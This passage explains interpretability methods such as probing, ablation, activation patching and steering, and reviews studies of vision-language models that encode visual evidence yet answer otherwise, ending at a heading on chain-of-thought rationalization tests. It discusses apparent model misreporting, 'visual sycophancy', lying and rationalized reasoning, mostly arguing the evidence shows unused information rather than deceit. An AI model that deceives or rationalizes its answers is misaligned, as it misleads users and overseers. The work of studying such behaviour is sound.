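In an ablation, researchers overwrite part of a model's computation, such as the output of one attention head, and measure how the answer changes. They may replace it with zeros, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output for an unrelated input. Zero is an extreme value for a component whose output normally lies between 4 and 6. If the professor's hint stops working after the ablation, the model needed that component to follow the hint. But the component may still have a general purpose, such as keeping track of the option letters.

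Amnesic probing is more selective, because it removes one decoded property and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. For a linear probe with weights w, the simplest version is:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) × w

The color probe described earlier had w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5, and was applied to the hidden state h = (2, −1, 0.5). Since w · h is 0.5 and w · w is 5.25, removing the part of h along w gives an h′ of about (1.90, −1.05, 0.69), and w · h′ is 0. The same edit makes the probe return 62% for every picture, because only b still contributes. A newly trained probe may find the color along another direction, so researchers repeat the step until no linear probe succeeds.

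In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's hidden states and measured how its word predictions changed. They found that high probe accuracy does not mean the model uses the property for its predictions. A drop in performance also needs to be compared with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions, which may do similar damage.

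Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the logit of B, and a later head adds 2 extra points when the first one is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the logit by only 1 point, so the researcher underestimates its normal contribution by two thirds. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites research by McGrath and colleagues that found this backup behavior in large language models.

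### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. Suppose two prompts are identical except that the professor favors B in one, called "clean," and A in the other, called "corrupted." Researchers run the model on the clean prompt and save its hidden states. They then run it on the corrupted prompt, replace the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one, and let the model compute the rest. The patching score is the share of the gap between the two runs that this restores:

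D = logit of B − logit of A

patching score = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

| Run | Logit of B | Logit of A | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Corrupted | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0% |
| Corrupted, patched at layer 10 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 30% |
| Corrupted, patched at layer 20 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 60% |

The patch at layer 20 restores 3 of the 5 points and changes the answer to B. The patch at layer 10 restores 1.5 points. A is still the more probable answer, but B is now 0.61 times as probable as A, up from 0.14.

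Some patches score 100% no matter how the model works. Since the prompts differ in one letter, patching that letter's position before the first layer recreates the clean run. Patching the final position after the last layer copies the finished answer, as Ding and Zhang did with their causal questions. Only the scores for patches between these two show where the model holds the information on its way to the answer.

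A high score shows that the copied state is sufficient to change the answer, given everything else in the corrupted run. To test whether it is necessary, researchers patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and check whether B loses its lead. The two tests can give different results. If two heads carry the professor's opinion and either one is enough, patching one of them into the corrupted run yields B, but corrupting one of them in the clean run changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, patching one into the corrupted run doesn't yield B, but corrupting one in the clean run makes B lose its lead.

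### Steering and interchange tests

Steering adds a chosen direction v to a hidden state, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + α × v

The steering direction is often the difference between two averages, such as the average hidden state for prompts in which the professor favors B and the average for those in which the professor favors A. Patching a whole hidden state inserts one that the model computed for some input, but steering can create states far from any the model computes. If strong steering makes the model answer B, this shows only that steering can produce that answer. Steering is more convincing when it agrees with patching. When Ma and Rui steered their rhyming models, the line break again mattered only in Gemma-3-27B, although they needed far more data to show this.

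Interchange tests compare the network with a proposed algorithm. In causal abstraction, a framework that Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, a researcher claims that some part of the hidden state plays the role of a variable in that algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The algorithm computes two variables, "left" for whether the first two objects are equal and "right" for whether the last two are, then compares them.

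For circle, circle, star, moon, "left" is true and "right" is false, so the answer is "false." Replacing the value of "left" with its value from an input that begins with star, moon makes both variables false, so the algorithm's answer becomes "true." The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether its answer also becomes "true." Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

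A variable may be spread over many entries of the hidden state. Distributed alignment search, also from Geiger's group, therefore learns a rotation that lets a few coordinates represent the variable. It adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until swapping those coordinates produces the answers that the algorithm predicts. High accuracy on new inputs is stronger evidence than one successful patch, because the algorithm has to predict the effects of many different swaps. However, the search optimizes only for the predicted answers, not for finding the pathway that the network normally uses.

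### Edited states that never occur naturally

An edit can combine ordinary values into a state that the model never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that fill a circle. If the radius is 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the circle. They also tested three common methods on language models: adding a difference between averages, rebuilding a state from learned features, and a version of distributed alignment search. All three produced states that diverged from the natural ones.

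A difference between edited and natural states is harmless to many conclusions if the later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which the difference affects the result. The network adds up the outputs of three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive, and assigns a state to class A if the sum is above zero. The third unit outputs zero for every natural state. They added the difference between the average A state and the average B state to two B states, and the network assigned both to class A. For one of them, the sum of 0.5 came entirely from the third unit. When they moved that edited state to the nearest point between the natural A states, the third unit's output dropped to zero and the network no longer chose A.

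Some side effects appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal below 1 normally never triggers a third class, C. After the same edit, any signal above 0.75 triggers it. A researcher who tested the edit only with weaker signals would miss this change. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far edited states are from natural ones and test each edit in several contexts.

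### Effects through a dormant path

Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can succeed even when the direction it edits plays no part in the unedited computation. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. Changing the second would affect the output, but it is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every natural input. The state is (1, 0) for prompt P and (−1, 0) for prompt Q.

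Patching the first entry from Q into P has no effect, because the later layers ignore it. Patching the second has no effect either, because it is 0 in both states. But consider a patch along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1:

patched state = state P + (v · state Q − v · state P) × v

= (1, 0) + (−0.71 − 0.71) × (0.71, 0.71)

= (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The second entry is now −1, so the later layers receive a signal that no natural input produces. The difference between the prompts came from the disconnected entry, but the effect on the output came through the dormant one. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the diagonal carries the information that distinguishes the prompts.

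Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to add "Mary" to sentences that first mention Mary and John and then break off at "John gave a bottle of milk to." Earlier research had shown that the model uses the order of the names, and that the feed-forward network in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search to look for the name order there, as well as in the whole hidden state after layer 8.

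They patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model choose the wrong name. Because the right answer is the same in both prompts, there is no gap to restore, so their score is the share of the model's preference for the right name that the patch removes. A score above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Place | Patch along the direction found | Same, without its disconnected part | Patch of everything at that place |
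|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Hidden state after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward network, most of the effect depended on a part that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole feed-forward network slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the hidden state passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward network's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the model learned.

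In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion." They point out that hidden states naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may also have a large disconnected part. They demonstrate this with a toy network from the original paper. For an input x, its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x.

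Suppose x is 1 and the donor's value is 5. Patching the third entry, which carries the signal, changes the output to 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two entries turns the state into (3, 2, 1) and also gives 5, through the dormant second entry. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the genuine direction, the output rose only one fifth as much, to 1.8. By that test, the genuine direction would count as an illusion.

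This result depends on the length of the direction that remains after the removal. Wu and colleagues left it shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling it to that length turns the state into (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output into 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the genuine direction passes, contrary to their claim that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. The illusory direction passes too, because the output depends on a single combination of the three entries, and both directions have the same connected part. So the toy network can't show whether the test works, and the evidence from GPT-2 matters more.

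Wu and colleagues object to the measure used there. The patch that scored 46.7% changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three components with such an effect could change it together. Both descriptions of the score are right, but neither explains why the effect mostly vanishes without the disconnected part.

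In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted dormant paths in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to study how readily searches exploit such paths. The paths were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not affect the models' normal answers. Liu and Chen could switch the paths off to find out which edits had depended on them.

In one task, models had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she." When planted paths drove individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful edits found by distributed alignment search worked mainly through those paths. Two common measures of distance from natural states did worse than chance at identifying the edits that worked through the wrong mechanism, because those edits tended to lie closer to natural states than the others. A small distance from natural states therefore doesn't guarantee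 that an edit worked as intended.

Liu and Chen instead checked the layers after the edit. They repeated each edited run while holding every later unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended heavily on activity outside that range. This supports Wu and colleagues' view of how common the problem is, but only for paths the check can detect. The check caught 80% to 94% of successful edits that worked through planted paths pushing units out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that worked through planted paths keeping every unit within its range.

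Unmodified Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. Liu and Chen barred the search from using the direction it would normally find and the strongest direction of variation. On a grammar task, 49 of the 154 edits that still succeeded depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This model had no planted paths to switch off, so Liu and Chen could not confirm that these edits used the wrong mechanism. In Pythia-6.9B, 2,232 edits on three tasks succeeded under a similar restriction, and none depended heavily on out-of-range activity.

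### Mappings that do the work themselves

Interchange tests can also mislead if the mapping between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, such a mapping can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. Two of the assumptions are that the hidden states retain everything about the input and that, at every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output. A sufficiently powerful mapping can therefore recover the inputs, compute the algorithm's answer and choose a hidden state that produces it, even if the network computes none of the algorithm's intermediate steps. Hewitt and Liang's large probe had a similar problem, because it could learn random tags by itself.

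The experiments went further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with Mary and John even in language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear mappings came close to 100% only in the fully trained version of a model with 410 million parameters.

The theorem proves that a mapping exists, but not that we can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Still, Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples they had not used for training, so success on new examples of the same kind is not enough protection. Restricting the search to linear mappings avoids the problem, but assumes that models encode the relevant information linearly. This restriction also doesn't rule out dormant paths, since a patch along the diagonal is linear.

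### Corrupted inputs, metrics and donors

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a patch tests. If the professor favors A in one prompt and B in the other, only the favored option differs. If the corrupted prompt omits the professor's sentence, the patch may also carry the information that an expert gave an opinion. The choice of corrupted prompt can also change the score even if the patched output stays the same. In the example above, a patched difference of 1 scored 60%. If the corrupted prompt had produced a difference of 0 instead of −2, the same output would score (1 − 0) / (3 − 0), or 33%.

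The result also depends on the metric. The patch at layer 10 scored 30% on logits but would count as a complete failure if only the chosen option were recorded. Logits are better for detecting a partial contribution, while the chosen option is more relevant to the claim that the information decided the answer.

A null result applies only to the edit that produced it. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes reporting a failed test only as "not established" for the one intervention, location, output measure and strength tested. For example, when Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B at the line break, the patches started to redirect the rhyme only around layer 30 and had their greatest effect at layer 33, so a test at layer 10 would have missed the effect.

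They then patched individual attention heads at the line break, and none had a measurable effect. Patching the three heads that attended most to the rhyme word also did almost nothing, but patching five heads made the model use the other rhyme 46% of the time. Wu and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-2. No single head in layer 8 gave an interchange accuracy above 0% for the order of the names, but the layer's whole attention output reached about 48%.

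A null result is also uninformative if the donor (the run that supplies the new state) could not have produced the predicted change. The size of a patch along a direction depends on the difference between donor and recipient. If the professor favors B in both prompts, that difference is close to zero, so the patch has almost no effect even in a model that relies entirely on the professor. A donor without the professor's sentence could at most return the model to the answer it would give without the hint. To predict a switch to C, researchers need a donor in which the professor favors C.

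Positive results also require a comparison between donors, because patching in almost any hidden state from another run can change the output. Eftekharizadeh therefore separates the general effect of a patch from the effect of the donor's specific content. Suppose a donor in which the professor favors C raises the probability of C by 20 percentage points, while a neutral donor of the same length raises it by 15. Only 5 of the 20 points are evidence that the model used the professor's choice.

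### When an edit shows that a model used information

Researchers can write that a model used a piece of information, on the kind of prompt they tested, if their edit meets these conditions:

1. They fixed the layer, position, strength and predicted change before they looked at the test results.
2. The output moves toward the value that the donor carries, and it moves further than after a matched edit without that value. This may require controls with scrambled labels and an audit of the size of the edits.
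3. The effect holds for prompts and wordings that played no part in finding the edit, and any learned mapping is too simple to work out the answer by itself.
4. The effect persists when they remove the disconnected part of the edit and keep the later layers within their natural patterns of activity.
5. Corrupting the information in an otherwise normal run weakens the answer. If it doesn't, they have shown that another copy or a backup component makes up for the loss.

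Researchers can currently check the fourth condition only in part. A version of Liu and Chen's test that checks for unusual combinations of units detected many of the planted paths in which each unit looked normal on its own. But on the "he" or "she" task in Qwen2.5-7B, none of their methods reliably beat chance on such paths.

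## Vision-language models that encode one answer and give another

A vision-language model can call a blue banana yellow for three reasons. It may fail to encode the color, so that its hidden states are the same as for a yellow banana. It may encode the color but fail to use it, so that the hidden states contain "blue" but the answer doesn't depend on it. Or it may misreport the color, arriving at "blue" as its answer to the question but outputting "yellow". Only misreporting comes close to fitting the accusation that a model saw one thing and said another. Several studies from 2026 used probes, the logit lens and patching to tell such failures apart, and some describe their results as split beliefs or as knowing without saying. Their measurements mostly distinguish failing to encode the information from failing to use it.

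### Answers about a black image

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, took the evidence away instead of decoding it. They asked nine open-weight models 1,000 questions each about photographs, then repeated every question with a black image of the same size. They computed three scores for each combination of model and question:

- Latent Anomaly Detection (LAD) measures how much more probable the black image makes statements such as "The image is completely black." For each of six statements, they take the average log probability per token with the black image and subtract the average with the photograph. LAD is the largest of the six differences.
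- The Visual Necessity Score (VNS) measures how far the probabilities of the next token move. At one position, it is the sum of p × log(p / q) over all tokens, where p is a token's probability with the photograph and q its probability with the black image. If "two" has 90% and "none" 10% with the photograph, and the reverse with the black image, the sum is 1.76. VNS averages this over the 30% of positions where it is largest.
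- The Competition Score (CS) is the average log probability per token of the model's own response to the black image, minus that of the statement that LAD selected.

| Category | LAD | VNS | Response to the black image | Share, old rule | Share, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | up to 1.5 | any | any | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | above 1.5 | up to 1 | any | 18.6% | 18.6% |
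| Visual sycophancy | above 1.5 | above 1 | gives an answer | 75.9% | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | above 1.5 | above 1 | refuses or calls the image blank | 0% | 47.8% |

The first four versions of the paper, which appeared from March 2026 on, used CS to separate the last two categories. They counted a positive CS as visual sycophancy because Hong and Quan assumed that any response to a black image had to be invented. But many models had replied that the image was black, and those replies also get a positive CS, since a model nearly always assigns a higher probability to its own wording than to a sentence fixed in advance. For example, if a model's own refusal has an average log-probability of −0.3 per token and the fixed statement averages −2, CS is 1.7, and the old rule counts an explicit refusal as sycophancy.

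CS was positive in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases that reached this step, and 4,299 of them were refusals. There was already a sign of the mistake in the original results, where Qwen3-VL-32B invented an answer for only 1.1% of black images but 98.9% of its cases counted as visual sycophancy. Hong and Quan now have a language model read each response and judge whether it commits to an answer. This lowered the share of visual sycophancy from 75.9% to 28.1%, and they withdrew the claim that it is the dominant failure. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its visual sycophancy also changed from +0.60 to −0.65, so more accurate models now show less of it.

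Linear probes distinguished black images from photographs with at least 99% accuracy in every model. The corrected paper also narrows its interpretation of this result, concluding only that the hidden states indicate that the image is missing. It no longer concludes that models preserve the relevant evidence and ignore it. The experiment could not have shown this, because a black image contains no evidence about how many dogs were in the photograph.

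The label "split beliefs" makes the remaining 28.1% of responses sound more puzzling than they are. Two annotators read a sample of them, and 20 of the 25 on which they agreed gave a direct answer without any sign that the image was blank. LAD shows that the black image made an admission more probable, but it measures only the relative change. At the cutoff of 1.5, a six-token sentence becomes about 8,000 times as probable, so it might rise from one in ten billion to about one in a million, and the model would still almost never write it. Direct answers are therefore compatible with LAD, although Hong and Quan see a contradiction. The share of split beliefs also depends on the cutoffs, falling from 35.8% to 14.7% when the VNS cutoff is raised from 0.5 to 2. Hong and Quan add that nobody pressures the models in this test, and that by "sycophancy" they do not mean a search for approval.

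### What the hidden states contain when the answer is wrong

To test whether models encode the right answer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used probes to compare each recolored picture with its ordinary counterpart, such as a blue banana with a yellow one. A tenth of the way through the layers, the probes already scored between 0.865 and 1.000, where 0.5 is chance. They were about equally confident whether the model went on to name the picture's color or the object's usual one. Encoding strength scored only 0.528 at predicting which color the model would name, so weak encoding doesn't seem to explain why a model gets one object right and another wrong.

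Nooralahzadeh and colleagues concede that probes trained on specific attribute labels would test more directly whether the models encode the attribute. Their probes may have learned only to separate recolored pictures from ordinary ones, perhaps through traces of the editing, and not to separate blue from red. They also report that the gap between the two colors' scores in the final layer predicts how often a model succeeds, with a correlation of 0.847. This is nearly true by definition, because they count a success when the picture's color has the higher final score.

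In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) looked for the right answer in the middle layers of three models when they had answered wrongly. Zhang took 200 wrong answers from each model on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, and applied the logit lens at the last text position. The right answer was the top token in at least one of the middle layers examined in 74.5% of the errors for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5% for InternVL3-8B.

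These rates do not look like evidence that the models had seen the right answer once the two kinds of error are separated. Zhang reports hits for 95% to 100% of the wrong "no" answers but for fewer than 5% of the wrong "yes" answers. Since the right answer to a question wrongly answered "no" is "yes," the middle-layer readout was "yes" before almost every wrong "no," and it was almost never "no" before a wrong "yes." A readout that was "yes" for every question, whatever the picture showed, would produce the same pattern. In LLaVA, 148 of the 200 errors were wrong "no" answers, so a constant "yes" would score 74%, almost exactly the rate Zhang measured.

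The results for the other two models are harder to interpret. By Zhang's counts, 158 of Qwen's 200 errors were wrong "no" answers and 42 were wrong "yes" answers. A hit rate of 91% means 182 hits, so at least 24 of the 42 wrong "yes" answers (57%) must have been hits. This is far more than 5%, so the 91% and 5% figures can agree only if they come from different ranges of layers. A wide range also makes hits more likely. InternVL3's range covers 21 layers, and if the top token switches between "yes" and "no" anywhere in that range, either answer would count as encoded.

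A hit in this study is therefore not evidence that the model used the picture. It could be if the readout depended on what the picture shows. To test this, one could ask about a present and an absent object in the same photograph and check whether the middle-layer readout is "yes" for the present object and "no" for the absent one. Zhang says that the category "encoded but disconnected" does not imply that the middle layers know the answer.

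### Estimating how often evidence goes unused

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of a constant "yes" by asking for the color, material or shape of an object, with 5 to 15 options. They read the hidden states at the image patches that show the object. In the two models they tested, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image comes before the question, and each position can draw only on earlier ones. Whatever these states encode must therefore come from the image, not the question.

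Suppose a traffic light is red and the model answers "green." The logit lens ranks every word in the vocabulary at each patch of the traffic light. For each layer, the researchers calculate the share of other colors that rank below "red" and average it over the patches. A small classifier uses these layer scores to predict whether the evidence for "red" is present. A second classifier predicts whether the model has located the traffic light. Together, the best versions of the two classifiers scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen on test images.

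Both verdicts were positive for 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's. Veikherman and colleagues attribute these errors to evidence that the model encoded but did not use successfully. Since a probe can be wrong in both directions, they also derived bounds. Let u be the true share of errors in which the evidence was encoded, and r the probability that the probe reports nothing when the evidence really is missing. The errors without encoded evidence make up a share of 1 − u, and the probe reports nothing for a fraction r of them. It may also miss some evidence that is there. So:

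share of errors where the probe reports nothing ≥ r × (1 − u)

u ≥ 1 − (share of errors where the probe reports nothing) / r

Nobody can measure r directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. The researchers therefore covered the object with 30% noise and used the rate at which the probe then reported nothing as an estimate of r. For LLaVA, the probe reported nothing for 15.6% of the original errors, and the published lower bound of 77.5% implies an r of about 0.69. The lower bound for Qwen is 61.0%. The researchers calculated an upper bound the same way, using images in which everything except the object is blurred, but blurring changed the results so little that this bound is less informative.

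The lower bound holds only if the probe finds no evidence at least as often when evidence is truly missing as it does on the noisy images. Veikherman and colleagues consider this assumption cautious because noise at this level leaves some evidence in place. But it can fail if the probe relies on associations. If a model recognizes a table but encodes nothing about its surface, "wood" may still rank high at those patches because tables are often wooden. The probe would then wrongly indicate that the model had extracted evidence of the material. Noise that makes the table harder to recognize would weaken this association, so the noisy images would make the probe look more reliable than it is. LLaVA's lower bound would fall to 61% if r were really 0.4, and to 22% if it were 0.2.

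The probe can also give a positive result when the right value ranks below the wrong one that the model chose. For example, the patches of the traffic light might support "red" over most colors but support "green" even more. In that case, the model would have used the visual evidence it had, but that evidence would have been misleading. One could check this by applying the same probe to the model's wrong answer.

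In some tasks, no single piece of evidence amounts to the answer. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of cards with prices, weights and other properties, and asked them to choose a set of compatible items within a budget. On problems with eight items, Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every card correctly in 362 of 400 cases but chose a valid set in only 5.8% of those. Probes could identify which items belonged to the solution better than chance, but Dai and colleagues do not conclude that the model had solved the problem internally. Separate guesses about eight items may not produce a set that meets all the conditions.

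### Whether the models used what they encoded

Patching can show whether a model's answer depends on the color it encodes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran nine of their models on recolored pictures and inserted hidden states from runs on the normally colored versions, at a middle layer chosen with the logit lens. Replacing only the last token's state, as is usual for text models, left 90% to 98% of outputs unchanged, but replacing the states at all positions switched 60% to 84% of outputs from the picture's color to the object's usual color.

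The second result doesn't show that the chosen layer has a special role. Later layers receive only the states that the patched layer passes on. If all of these come from the yellow banana picture, the model must begin its answer as it would for a yellow banana, whichever layer the researchers choose. Replacing the states at every position therefore amounts to swapping the picture.

In seven of the nine models, replacing only the image positions had at least 97% of the full effect, while replacing only the text positions changed almost nothing. At that depth, the color information that affects the answer is still spread over the image positions, and later layers collect it from there, which is why patching the last token fails. The result also shows that when the models answered correctly, the encoded blue helped produce the answer "blue."

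The patching experiment reveals little about the wrong answers, though. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues stress that no output switched from the usual color to the picture's, but this was to be expected, because the inserted states came from ordinary pictures and couldn't have pushed an answer toward blue. To study the errors, one could patch states from the yellow banana into the runs that ended in "yellow" and measure the probability of "blue." If that probability falls, the model had used the blue, but something else outweighed it. If it stays the same, the blue had played no part.

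When Zhang patched runs with wrong answers, across combinations of layer and position, the patches corrected none of 50 answers in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and at most one of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer is not causally active, but the choice of donors undermines this conclusion. Suppose a picture contains a chair and the model, asked whether there is one, wrongly answers "no." The right answer is "yes," so Zhang's rule requires a donor question with the opposite right answer, which the model has correctly answered "no." The patch then inserts a state from a run that ended in "no" into another run that ended in "no," and counts as a success only if the answer becomes "yes."

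Such a donor cannot supply the answer that the test requires. If the model relied completely on the patched state, the patch would make it answer "no" again, so the predicted result is the same whether or not the state matters. Zhang had a good reason for the rule, because a donor whose right answer is also "yes" might transfer its "yes" to the other run, and we would learn nothing about the picture. But the rule leaves only donors that transfer the wrong answer, and these can produce a success only by disrupting the computation in some other way.

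This may be what happened in the one exception. Patching a single attention head in layer 20 of InternVL3 corrected 13 of 50 answers in one sample and 16 of 50 in another. In the second, patching in a random vector of the same size corrected 7 answers and patching in a vector of zeros corrected 5, although neither vector contains an answer. The test of individual heads in Qwen is also hard to assess. Zhang reports 12,600 runs, but the layers, positions, heads and pairs listed would require 100,800.

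Dai and colleagues handled the problem of imprinting with a better control. They altered one card to make an unsuitable item look attractive and kept the problems that Qwen2.5-VL-3B had solved before the change but not after it. They then patched the failed runs with states from a donor run, either on the same problem before the change or on a different problem. With four items and a patch at block 24, the same-problem donor restored a valid answer in 88% of cases and the different-problem donor in almost none. A general effect of inserting states from a successful run would have appeared with both donors. The result still doesn't show that the failed run contained the solution, because the solution came from the donor run.

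To strengthen the visual information the model already has, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the text to the object's patches in every layer, by a factor of about 7 before the weights are rescaled. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which their probe had found evidence and 12% of the other errors, but it also made about 5% of the correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate where the probe had found evidence suggests that it detects something the model can use. However, three quarters of those errors remained, and the two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty. Increasing attention to a region of the same size elsewhere in the image would show how many corrections come from the disturbance alone.

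Zhang similarly added the middle-layer scores to LLaVA's final scores. This turned 128 of 149 wrong "no" answers into "yes" but corrected none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers. A general push toward "yes" would have the same effect, and Zhang notes that applying one such intervention to the whole benchmark does not raise accuracy.

### When a different question gets the right answer

Asking about the same picture in another way gives the most direct evidence that a model can use what it encodes. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B this way with 39 photographs. When asked whether a photograph contained a certain object, such as a lamp, the model answered "yes" all 39 times when the object was there and all 39 times when it wasn't. When asked which of two objects was in the picture, such as a lamp or a dog,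 it was right in 75 of 78 trials, or 77 if "Dalmatian" counts as a dog. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the model could not succeed by always choosing the first option.

The author also used a variant of the logit lens to rank words from a vocabulary of 32,000 at the image positions. Objects in the picture had a median rank of 16. An absent object had a rank of 111 if the question mentioned it and 430 if it did not. The question came before the image in these tests, so its wording could influence the image positions, but the absent lamp it mentioned was still much less prominent than objects in the picture. The ordinary logit lens gave the same order.

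At the position where the model was about to answer, its preference for "yes" over "no" began to rise around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20, with nearly the same curve whether or not the object was in the picture. Zhang's study, which used the same LLaVA model and some of the same layers, lacks this comparison. The result supports the suspicion that a "yes" in the middle layers doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

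The forum post attributes the failure to a bias toward "yes" that outweighs the visual evidence. That is plausible, but the two questions also have different requirements. A model can choose between a lamp and a dog by comparing the evidence for each, but to say that there is no lamp, it also needs a threshold for how weak the evidence for a lamp must be. It might therefore encode stronger evidence for a dog than for a lamp without concluding that there is no lamp. The correct choice shows that the model can extract and use the relevant information, but not that it had reached the right answer to the yes-or-no question and withheld it.

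The author then edited the encoded content by swapping the directions for "dog" and "cat" at the input positions, and the model described a Dalmatian on grass as a cat with black and white spots. Swapping the directions for two unrelated words at the same strength had no effect. The full change required an edit about 25% to 50% stronger than an exact swap, but the model's descriptions probably do depend on these directions. The same information can therefore matter for a description and have little effect on a yes-or-no answer.

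The wording of a prompt can also determine whether an edit changes the answer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten models which quarter of a picture an object was in, with four lettered options. They averaged the hidden states at the object's word in the question for each quarter, then pushed individual states toward a different quarter by five times the difference between the averages. When the prompt asked for only a letter, the push moved answers toward the new quarter more than a random push of the same size did, in all ten models. Up to about layer 8, the push had almost no effect. In Janus-Pro-7B, its advantage over random pushes reached 32.5 percentage points at layer 12.

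In eight of the ten models, adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced the effect to less than one point. The effect returned in all ten when the prompt told the model to describe where it saw the object. Wang and Xu's choice of measurement explains part of this contrast, because a model that is about to reason won't normally begin with an option letter. They therefore repeated the edit in three models just before each wrote its letter, and the edit again raised the score of the letter it was meant to favor. In InternVL3-8B, the edit had raised that score even at the start of the reasoning, without changing which letter scored highest.

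Whether such an edit works thus depends on the layer, the prompt and when its effect is measured. Even an edit that strongly affects the option letters may not affect complete written answers. In Janus-Pro-7B, similar edits didn't change the accuracy of those answers.

### What "saw" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model saw the blue banana if the picture changed its hidden states, but a black image would also pass that test. In a stronger sense, an outside classifier can recover "blue" from those states. In a still stronger sense, the model can use the color, for instance by choosing correctly when a question offers both "blue" and "yellow". But "it saw blue and said yellow" suggests that the model had represented "blue" as its answer to the question, and none of these studies establishes that. Decoding "blue" from a middle layer just before the model answers would be a start, but researchers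 would also have to show that the decoded color depends on the picture and that the model treats it as more than just one of several candidates.

A rationalization leaves out what produced the answer. If the encoded blue had no effect on the answer "yellow," an explanation that doesn't mention blue leaves out no cause, so a failure to use evidence does not by itself make an explanation a rationalization. Blue may instead have had some influence but been outweighed, in which case a complete account would mention it as a consideration against "yellow." To find a rationalization, researchers would have to identify what did produce "yellow" and compare it with the reasons the model gives, which these studies did not do.

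A failure to use evidence is also not a lie. LLaVA answered "yes" whether or not the lamp was there, although its hidden states distinguished the two cases. A liar could give the same answers, but a general bias toward "yes" explains them without any intent to mislead. To support a charge of lying, researchers would have to show that the model represented "there is a lamp" as false and that this representation helped produce the answer.

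## Tests of reasoning written before the answer

To show that a chain of thought is a rationalization, researchers need evidence that something the text leaves out settled the answer and shaped the reasoning to fit. They also need evidence that the reasoning did not produce the answer, which readers naturally assume it did because it comes first. In the professor case, the professor's opinion would have to lead the model both to B and to the argument for B, and the model would have to answer B even if the argument were different.

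Finding an early answer with a probe doesn't test whether that answer shaped the reasoning or whether the reasoning affected the final answer. Macar's group resampled reasoning steps and found that text shaped by a hint can carry the hint's influence to the answer, so such text can do more than justify an answer already chosen. Researchers have since tested these two links using the model's internals, usually one at a time.

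### Attribution graphs

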